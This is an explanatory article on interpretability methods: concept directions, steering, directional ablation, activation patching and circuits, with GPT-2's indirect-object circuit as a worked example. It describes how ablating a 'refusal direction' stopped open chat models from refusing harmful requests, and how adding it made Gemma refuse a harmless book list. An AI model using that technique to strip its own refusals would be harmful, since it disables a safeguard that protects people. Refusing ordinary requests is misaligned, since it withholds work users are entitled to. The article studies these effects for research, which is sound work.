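# Concept Directions and Circuits in Language Models: What Finding a Single Direction Does and Does Not Show

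## How language models carry concepts and compute with them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output by examining and editing the numbers inside the network. Research on language models has produced two quite different kinds of findings. Some researchers report a *concept direction*, a direction in the space of those internal numbers along which the model's state differs depending on whether the text contains a concept. Others report a *circuit*, an account of the parts of the model that compute something, the parts that use the result, and the connections between them. A direction is much easier to find, since in the simplest case it takes two averages and a subtraction. When editing the direction also changes the model's behaviour, the direction can look like most of a circuit. Judging whether it is requires knowing roughly how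 these models work inside.

### The residual stream

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. The vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts: an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds it on. Writing *h* for the activation at position *i* when it enters a layer:

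$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \text{Attn}(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde h_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde h_i)$$

The running sum at a token position is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out this way of looking at transformers, and describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. A component "writes" to it by adding a vector and "reads" from it by multiplying the current sum by a matrix, and the layers have no other way to affect one another. (Real models also rescale the stream before each block. The formulas here leave that out, as most introductions do.)

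The residual stream has no privileged basis. If someone rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The 1,204th number in an activation therefore has no particular reason to mean anything alone, so researchers look for concepts along arbitrary directions instead. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but many more neurons share it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

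### Attention heads and MLPs

An attention block consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Heads move information between token positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position *i* as

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j W_{OV}$$

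where the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The model gets these weights by comparing position *i* with each position *j* up to and including it, through a second matrix, $W_{QK}$. The QK part therefore settles where the head looks, and the OV part settles what it copies from there and in what form the copy arrives. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit of a head. In what follows, "circuit" keeps its wider sense.

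The separation between the two parts is strict enough to cause errors. Elhage and colleagues studied very small models with attention blocks and no MLPs, and found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK part of such a head matches "keep" with the current word, "in" or "at", and the OV part maps "keep" to the continuations "mind" and "bay". The head never compares the current word with the continuation, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK part is easier to inspect, because one can plot the attention weights. The OV part carries a dense vector, and there is no reason to expect its individual numbers to match anything a person could name, so *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) treats the OV part as the opaque half of attention.

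An MLP works on each token position separately. Leaving out constant terms, its output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_u g(h \cdot k_u)\, w_u$$

Each neuron *u* has an input vector $k_u$ and an output vector $w_u$. The dot product $h \cdot k_u$ measures how far the stream points along $k_u$, the non-linear function *g* turns this into an activation strength, and the neuron adds $w_u$, scaled by that strength, to the stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret the input vectors as keys, which correlate with patterns in the training text, and the output vectors as values, which favour certain next tokens. They found shallow patterns in the lower layers and more semantic ones in the upper layers. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues mostly set them aside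 in their framework. They call this a major weakness and say they had much less success in understanding MLPs.

The MLP formula shows why it is natural to look for directions. Each neuron *u* responds only to the stream's component along the neuron's input vector $k_u$. Adding a vector $a v$ to the stream changes the neuron's input by exactly $a (v \cdot k_u)$, which is large if *v* lies along $k_u$ and zero if the two are perpendicular.

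The final activation at a position is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all heads and MLPs at that position, so the logits can be split into one contribution from each. Ferrando and colleagues use this to measure how much each component contributes directly to a prediction. The measure misses components that affect the prediction only through later components.

### Concept directions and the linear representation hypothesis

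The idea that meaning lies along directions is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". If this holds generally, adding the same vector turns the masculine member of any such pair into the feminine one. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the broader claim that every input feature a network represents corresponds to a direction in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact formal version, in which an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes.

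*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features networks use are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two open models, represent the days of the week in a circle, and other models represent numbers on a spiral. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because it allows any given feature to be nonlinear.

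Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. They describe an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which the result depended on the choice of feature. Researchers trained linear probes to recover the state of the board from the model's activations. A linear probe is a classifier that uses only weighted sums of an activation's numbers. Probes for "black" and "white" were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent. Someone who had tried only "black" and "white" might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

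The survey also distinguishes *formation* from *use*, which people often confuse. A feature is formed if a linear probe can recover it from the activation, and it is used if later computation relies on that representation to produce the output. A probe tests only for formation, so evidence about use has to come from an intervention.

### Finding a direction, adding it and removing it

The simplest way to find a direction is the *difference in means*. Run the model on a set of prompts with the concept and a set without it, take the activations at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

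$$r = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}, \qquad v = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of *r* gives the unit vector *v*, the concept direction. The dot product $v \cdot h$ then says how much of the direction an activation *h* contains. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction, and *directional ablation* removes whatever amount is there:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + a v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (v \cdot h)\, v$$

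Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used these operations to study when chat models decline a request.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations. Two prompts with the concept give (5, 5) and (3, 7), and two without it give (2, 1) and (0, 3). The averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2), so their difference is *r* = (3, 4). Dividing *r* by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The activation *h* = (2, 1), from a prompt without the concept, has a dot product with *v* of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

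- Steering with *a* = 5 gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5). The amount along *v* rises from 2 to 7, which is in the range of the prompts that had the concept.
- Directional ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The amount along *v* is now zero, and the part of *h* perpendicular to *v* is unchanged.

Ablation sets the activation's component along *v* to zero, which is below the values for the two prompts without the concept (2 and 2.4). Removing a direction therefore doesn't restore the value it has when the concept is absent. In a real model, this difference may or may not matter.

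The difference in means can also mix the concept with something else. Suppose that in the same example the first coordinate follows the concept, the second follows how formal the prompt is, and the prompts with the concept happened to be more formal. The difference in means, (3, 4), would then reflect formality more than the concept, and the calculation would not show this. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in real models. They store many features in overlapping parts of the space, which is called superposition, and a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting prompts can pick up other factors that occur together with the concept.

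### Activation patching

Steering and ablation can create activations that no ordinary text would produce, whereas *activation patching* uses values that the model computed itself. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the source prompt, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the destination prompt, replacing one activation with its saved value from the source run, and measures how far the output moves towards the source prompt's answer.

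*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets non-experts copy activations from one prompt into another. In one example, the model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When the researchers copied in the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answered "Paris". That activation evidently carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

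The experiment can find only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so patching a component that only registers the language of the text would do nothing. One could find that component by patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian. Heimersheim and Nanda add that results hold only for the kind of prompts used. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which covers models of up to six billion parameters, reports that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different interpretations.

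Copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary* to maintain it. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that responds only when A and B both do. Restoring A alone then has no effect because B is still inactive, but disrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C instead responds when either A or B does, restoring A is enough, but disrupting A alone has no effect because B still activates C. Copying only one way can therefore miss components that contribute to the behaviour.

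A researcher can also patch just the amount along a concept direction:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\, v$$

This intervention gives one quantity the value it had in the other run and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If the output changes accordingly, the quantity is a candidate *mediator*, an internal quantity through which an input's effect on the output passes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) measures a mediator's importance by its indirect effect, which is the value of some output measure in a normal run minus its value when the experimenter sets the mediator to something else. The definition covers heads, single neurons and whole layers as well as directions. Unlike the others, a direction is generally not part of the architecture, so someone has to construct it.

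### Quantities and operations

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a specified behaviour. They must say which components write a quantity to the residual stream, which read it, and by what paths.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example that is about as simple as a circuit can be. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters. (They warn that real circuits are much messier, and researchers grade them on criteria such as faithfulness, the share of the full model's effect that the circuit reproduces when everything outside it stays at baseline.)

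Suppose a researcher who knows none of this compares activations at the word "Peace", after the first layer, between prompts where "Nobel" comes before it and prompts where another word does. The difference in means is a "Nobel" direction. Adding it to a prompt without "Nobel" makes "Prize" more likely, and ablating it from "Nobel Peace" makes "Prize" less likely. The researcher learns from these edits that a quantity at this position affects the answer. But the researcher did not intervene on the head or the neuron separately, and the results would have been the same if five heads had shared the copying or a dozen neurons had shared the reading.

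The gap also appears in research methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes taking a network apart to find what role each part plays from starting with a concept and looking for something in the network that corresponds to it. The usual search for a direction takes the second approach, so it can succeed without anyone having taken the network apart.

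A direction is a quantity that a model may hold, and a circuit is a set of operations that produce and use quantities. Whether finding a direction amounts to finding a circuit depends on what evidence about a quantity can establish about the operations that produce and use it.

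## What a causally effective direction shows

When researchers report that a model has a direction for a concept, they may mean that they can decode the concept, because the model's activation along the direction predicts whether the text contains it. They may instead mean that editing the direction changes the model's behaviour, or that the direction is part of the mechanism the model uses without any editing. Only the claim about the mechanism concerns a circuit. Adding or removing a direction tests the claim about editing, but it is less clear how much such a test reveals about the mechanism.

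### Decoding and editing

Directions that are good for decoding can be poor for editing. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, an organisation that audits AI models, found this in early experiments on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Fabien trained probes to tell from the activations whether a sentence was about a woman or a man. To test a probe's direction, Fabien took two sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", and patched the amount along the direction from one run into the other. The probes did badly on this test. A direction that Fabien trained specifically to pass it did well, even on French sentences, although all the training sentences were in English. (In GPT-2, plain probes worked better, so the gap varies between models.)

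Fabien later noted that the trained directions worked much less well on web text in which a program had swapped the pronouns and names, and that removing the gender direction didn't consistently reduce bias on standard tests. Fabien had also pointed out that the patching test doesn't penalize a direction for carrying information beyond gender. If the model used one direction for a broader concept that includes gender, that direction would still pass.

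*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites two older findings about the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. Probes can fit randomly assigned labels, and a probe's accuracy in decoding a property doesn't correlate with how much that property matters to the model's performance.

### Pearl's ladder

*Position* argues that researchers should state claims about a model's internals in the language of causal inference. It mainly uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which sorts causal questions into three rungs. Questions of association are about what goes with what in data that nobody has interfered with. Questions of intervention are about what happens when someone changes something. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a single case if one thing had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't settle a question on a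 higher rung. Joshi and colleagues work through the example of refusal.

| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict whether the model refuses? | One can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Edits here change refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal, and whether the result holds for new kinds of prompt |
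| Counterfactual | The model answered this prompt. Would a certain change to its activations have made it refuse? | In this one run, the change would have caused refusal | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

A researcher who fixes a language model's prompt, weights and any random numbers can repeat its computation exactly with one activation changed. This seems to make counterfactual questions easier to answer than in medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient twice. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless place ordinary activation patching on the middle rung of the causal ladder, below counterfactuals. They argue that a counterfactual also needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed while the edited quantity changes. This objection seems weak if the claim is only about the network's own numbers, because the network's equations are that structural model. It is much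 stronger if the claim is about "the model's decision to refuse", because no number in the equations is labeled as that decision.

Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector that reliably shifts behaviour a *control handle*. A researcher would need further evidence to call it a variable in the model's own computation. Such evidence could include success on other kinds of text, or edits that combine with the rest of the computation as a causal account predicts.

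Papers often use wording that goes beyond this. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Language models classified the claims, with human oversight. The estimate depends heavily on treating verbs like "encodes" and "mediates" as causal claims, and some researchers probably meant them more loosely.

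Even evidence from the right rung may not *identify* the answer, because two hypotheses can predict the same result for every experiment anyone has run. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. You can't tell which is which by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but you can with a magnet.

### The refusal experiments

Arditi and colleagues, whose work has become the standard example of research on an effective direction, were originally looking for a circuit. They described the project in an April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a few months before the paper. They had first used activation patching and related methods to find heads and neurons that contribute to refusal. This gave them the rough outlines of a circuit but little insight, so they turned to directions. They hypothesized that many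 different harmful requests cause the model to form the same intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, removing the feature should block refusal, and adding it to a harmless request should cause the model to refuse.

Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute differences in means, and another 32 of each to choose one direction for each model. They removed the direction at every layer and token position, but added it at only one layer. Removing it made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful".

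Two details in the post make the result more convincing. The team had chosen each direction only for how well its removal worked, so adding it was a test that could have failed. They also added only as much of the direction as harmful prompts contain on average, an amount the model produces by itself. However, the measure of refusal was crude, because it checked whether an answer contained any of a list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry".

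Arditi and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof and say the direction's meaning is unclear. In the post, they suggest that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something people can't interpret.

### "Necessary and sufficient"

The paper also uses the words "necessary and sufficient" for the direction's role in refusal. Both words need qualifying.

Adding the direction is enough to cause a refusal only when the rest of the network is in place. Later layers still have to turn the direction into text, and they use the rest of the activation to do so. Gemma's refusal mentioned books and machine learning, and those details can't have come from the vector, which the team computed from other prompts. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary refusals happen this way, because the model may normally use a different mechanism.

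The evidence for necessity comes only from directional ablation, which sets the activation's component along the direction to zero. Setting that component to its average on harmless prompts would be a different test and might give a different result.

Removing the direction from every layer also makes it hard to tell at which layers it matters. The same direction may carry different information at different layers. Fabien found that the gender directions at different layers of GPT-J could point in quite different directions (they had low cosine similarity). If the same is true of refusal, ablating one direction at every layer removes the refusal signal at some layers and something unrelated at others.

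The results are also rates over sets of prompts, so a fall in the refusal rate doesn't show that every refusal depended on the direction. The model might refuse some kinds of request missing from the test set through a different mechanism. A more accurate claim is that, on prompts like those tested, zeroing the direction usually prevents refusal, and adding a typical amount usually causes it as long as the rest of the model runs as normal.

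### From the direction to a circuit

To get from these experiments to a circuit, one would need an argument along these lines, where *v* is the direction:

1. On the contrast prompts, activations differ on average along *v*.
2. Adding *v* produces the behaviour, and removing *v* prevents it.
3. The behaviour also depends on the amount along *v* when nobody edits the model.
4. The amount along *v* follows the concept on prompts in general, including those unlike the contrast prompts.
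5. Certain components write this amount to the residual stream, and certain others read it, by known paths.
6. Therefore these components and paths are the model's circuit for the concept.

The experiments directly establish the first two premises. Premise 3, about unedited runs, is a reasonable inference if the edited amounts are in the model's normal range, although an edit can sometimes work through a route that the model otherwise hardly uses. The experiments offer little support for premise 4 because the contrast prompts show only what happens when the concept is clearly present or clearly absent. They offer no support for premise 5 because the edits don't test any component separately, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

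### Two networks with the same direction

The argument can fail even in a network simple enough to check by hand. Suppose two networks each take two inputs, *a* and *b*, which are either 0 or 1. Each network writes a number onto a direction *d*, and outputs 1 if the value on *d* exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They differ only in the number they write:

$$\text{Network A: } \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1) \qquad\qquad \text{Network B: } a$$

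ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Network A therefore writes 1 only when both inputs are 1, while network B does not use *b*.

A researcher uses (1, 1) as the prompt with the concept and (0, 0) as the prompt without it. Both networks write 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so the difference in means is *d* for both. Adding *d* on (0, 0) raises the value from 0 to 1, and both networks output 1. Removing *d* on (1, 1) lowers the value to 0, and both output 0. The direction looks necessary and sufficient in each network. But without any edit, A outputs 0 on (1, 0) and B outputs 1.

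| Input (*a*, *b*) | A, unedited | B, unedited | Either network with *d* added | Either network with *d* removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns show that the edited networks give the same output on every input, so repeating the edits on all four would not have helped. The networks differ in how they compute the value on *d*, and the edits override that value.

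The same thing could happen with refusal. Let *a* mean that a request is about a dangerous topic, and *b* that the user wants to cause harm. A request for help with poisoning someone is (1, 1), a request for a reading list is (0, 0), and a question about how doctors treat poisoning is (1, 0). Network A would answer the medical question and network B would refuse. Arditi and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so their two sets probably differed in topic as well as intent. A difference in means from such prompts can't show which of the two matters. To find out, we would need prompts that share the topic and differ in intent.

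More varied prompts would reveal the difference between A and B, but not the difference between A and a network C that writes $a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$. C writes the same value as A on all four inputs, so no prompt and no edit to *d* can distinguish the two. They still compute the value differently. A has one neuron that responds when both inputs are 1, whereas C copies *a* and has a neuron that cancels the copy when *b* is 0. Disabling the neuron in each network would reveal this difference, because A would then write 0 on every input, while C would write *a*, as B does.

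### Different vectors with the same effect

Within a single network, different vectors can also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a proof of this for steering. They consider a researcher who can observe and edit the activations at one layer. When the edit is small, the change in the logits is roughly linear:

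$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here *o* is the list of logits, *α* is the strength of steering, and *J* is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each number in the activation. Suppose there is a vector $v_0$ for which $J v_0 = 0$. Such vectors make up the *null space* of *J*. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so steering with $v + v_0$ has the same effect as steering with *v*. For example, suppose activations consist of two numbers and the output is the first minus the second. Adding (1, 0) raises the output by 1. So does adding (2, 1), and so does adding (−4, −5), although that vector has a negative cosine similarity with (1, 0).

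Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that, within the linear approximation, every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that are not multiples of it. They assume that the functions in the model are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait such as formality to produce distinguishable activations, and that steering can affect the output.

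However, the proof also needs *J* to have a null space, and the three assumptions don't guarantee one. A language model has many more logits than activation dimensions, so every direction could have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the *effective* rank of *J* is lower in practice, but effective rank treats very small effects as zero, so this would only show that the vectors have nearly the same effect, which is weaker than what they claim to prove. *J* also depends on the prompt. A vector in the null space for one prompt may be outside it for another, and their definition of equivalence requires the same outputs on all prompts. Testing more prompts could therefore rule out many, perhaps all, of the supposed equivalents.

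Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments don't settle these points. They tested five traits in two open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. To estimate the size of the null space, they measured how many dimensions the activations vary in across 200 prompts, and found about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama. But this shows where activations usually lie, and later layers might still respond to changes in other directions. Also, if each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can't show variation in more than 200 dimensions. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that the space they measured is the null space of *J*.

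In another experiment, they added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text for the trait. The scores changed by only 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. But in a separate test, adding a random perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the logits 54 to 105 per cent as far as steering did. A vector in the null space wouldn't have moved them at all. The vectors were therefore equivalent only in their trait scores, which don't measure most of what can change in a text.

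The proof also covers only addition. Two vectors that have the same effect when added can have different effects when removed. In the two-number example, the activation (3, 1) gives an output of 2. Removing the direction (1, 0) by directional ablation changes the activation to (0, 1) and the output to −1. Ablation along (2, 1) changes the activation to (0.2, −0.4) and the output to 0.6. Arditi and colleagues tested both addition and removal, which narrows the possibilities more than addition alone. They also drew their candidates from differences between activations, rather than from all vectors that affect refusal.

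Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation "representational, not functional". Steering works, but its success doesn't show that the model itself uses that exact vector. This conclusion holds despite the problems with the proof, because a coarse measure of behaviour can't easily distinguish even vectors whose effects are only roughly similar.

### Why an effective direction is still evidence

If changing the amount along *v* at some layer changes the behaviour, something after that layer must respond to the change, and a complete account of the circuit has to explain that response. In the toy example, the experiments correctly showed that networks A, B and C all pass their decision through *d*, so a description of any of them that omitted *d* would be missing an essential part.

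The refusal results also make it less likely that models refuse requests about fraud, harassment and hacking by separate routes, each with its own direction. The test prompts in the post covered ten categories of harm, and removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal across them. If the routes were separate, many refusals should have remained. The same result appeared in multiple models, although related models are not independent tests. This supports the hypothesis that different harmful requests lead to a shared intermediate feature, or at least that their routes overlap heavily.

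However, the edit could have this effect even if *v* is not central to the model's normal mechanism. It might activate components that contribute little to ordinary refusals, as researchers have found in some patching experiments. To check, a researcher can take the dot product of each component's output with *v*, which measures how much the component contributes along that direction, then disable the largest contributors and see whether the model still refuses. When Arditi and colleagues published their post, they didn't fully understand how harmful text produces the direction or how the model turns it into the words of a refusal, though later research has identified some of the components involved.

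## What a circuit claims beyond a direction

Finding the components that write along a direction is only the first step in identifying a circuit. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit also have to explain where those components get their inputs, how they process them, and what happens to the result. They must also show that the rest of the model has little effect on the behavior being explained.

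### Nodes, edges and a baseline

One can draw a model's computation on a prompt as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, MLPs or single neurons, and an edge joins two nodes if one's output is part of the other's input. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so nearly every component has an edge to nearly every later one. The full graph therefore explains very little, and a circuit is informative because it keeps only a small part of it.

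To test a proposed circuit, one has to specify three things besides the subgraph itself:

- the behaviour, including the number that measures it
- the set of prompts on which the claim should hold
- the baseline, meaning the values that everything outside the circuit takes during the test

Once these are fixed, a researcher can run the circuit like a small model. To do this, they run the full model but replace the output of every node outside the circuit with its baseline value, then read the logits.

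A circuit's subgraph mostly shows which components write a value, which read it, and where the inputs come from. Any claim about what each component does with its inputs is an interpretation that needs its own tests, since a search program could return an accurate subgraph without anyone knowing what its components do.

A circuit's nodes can be directions in activation space instead of heads or neurons. Olah and colleagues defined circuits that way in 2020, and some recent work has returned to their definition.

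### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, studies how the model continues a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the behaviour by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

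The choice of measure matters even for a task this simple. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task and model, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. This figure is probably lower because the scoring is stricter, since a model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still rank a third word above both.

For the baseline, Wang and colleagues first tried setting outputs to zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They switched to each node's average output over prompts with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template. These averages preserve the grammar and the presence of a name, but not which name occurs twice. Averages over the original prompts would have preserved too much information, because all of those prompts repeat a name.

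A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The circuit does this with 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | the word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this word |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | the second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
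| Induction Heads | 4 | the second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and write the same kind of position signal |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | the last word | Fetch the signal from the second "John" and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | the last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | the last word | Attend to names and lower their logits |
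| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | the last word | Mostly take over if the Name Movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits with a method called path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output and lets the change spread through everything after it. Path patching tests connections between components as well as the components themselves. It sends the replacement along one chosen route, such as directly from the head to the logits, and holds the other heads at their original outputs.

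The team first searched for heads that affect the logits directly and found the Name Movers. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the team passed the activations of various names through each head's OV part. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

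The team next searched for heads that influence where the Name Movers attend. They found four S-Inhibition Heads that affect the Name Movers' *queries*, the side of the QK comparison that comes from the position the head attends from. When the team patched these paths, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John".

The S-Inhibition Heads could be passing on the name "John", its position in the sentence, or both. Wang and colleagues separated the possibilities by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts that changed one and kept the other. The results roughly fit

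$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

where $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Reversing only the position took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". If the team had compared prompts that differed in both respects and computed a single direction, they would have mixed the two signals.

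The position signal comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. Patching in their outputs from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The Induction Heads' role was a surprise because researchers knew them for continuing repeated text. If "Aunt Sally" has appeared earlier, such heads help the model predict "Sally" after the next "Aunt". Here, their output affects which positions later heads attend to less.

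Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their account and kept them running normally throughout. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them made the model unable to do the task. The researchers also didn't explain what determines where the S-Inhibition Heads attend.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues propose three tests for a circuit. One is *faithfulness*, which measures how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is set to baseline. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's performance.

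Later papers usually also subtract the score that remains when the whole model is at baseline. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gives the formula as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the measure of the behaviour and ∅ is the empty circuit, with all heads ablated. Suppose the full model scores 6, the circuit 4.8 and the empty circuit −2. Then

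$$\frac{4.8 - (-2)}{6 - (-2)} = \frac{6.8}{8} = 0.85$$

The circuit accounts for 85 per cent of the distance between baseline and full performance. Ignoring the baseline and dividing the circuit's score of 4.8 by the full model's 6 would have given 80 per cent, so a faithfulness score means little without its baseline. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model can also shift scores significantly.

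Although the ratio is described as a "share", it can be greater than 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for one type of ambiguous sentence scored 3.48, while one for another type, in the model Gemma, scored 0.07. A circuit can outperform its model by leaving out parts that work against the behaviour, such as the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, therefore plots faithfulness at several circuit sizes as a curve and takes two measures from it. A larger area under the curve means that the circuits perform better, and a larger area between the curve and 1 means that they differ more from the model, whether above or below. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used the same two measures to compare competing methods.

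A faithful circuit can still miss half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and succeeds if either one works. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful. *Completeness* exposes the omission by requiring circuit and model to stay similar when the same parts are missing from both. For every subset *K* of the circuit's nodes, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

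should be small. If someone proposes $C_1$ as the circuit and we remove all of it, the circuit has nothing left, but the model still succeeds through $C_2$.

GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. This was how they found those other heads, the Backup Name Movers. They suspect that dropout causes the effect, since it switches off random parts of the network during training and so favours networks with backup components.

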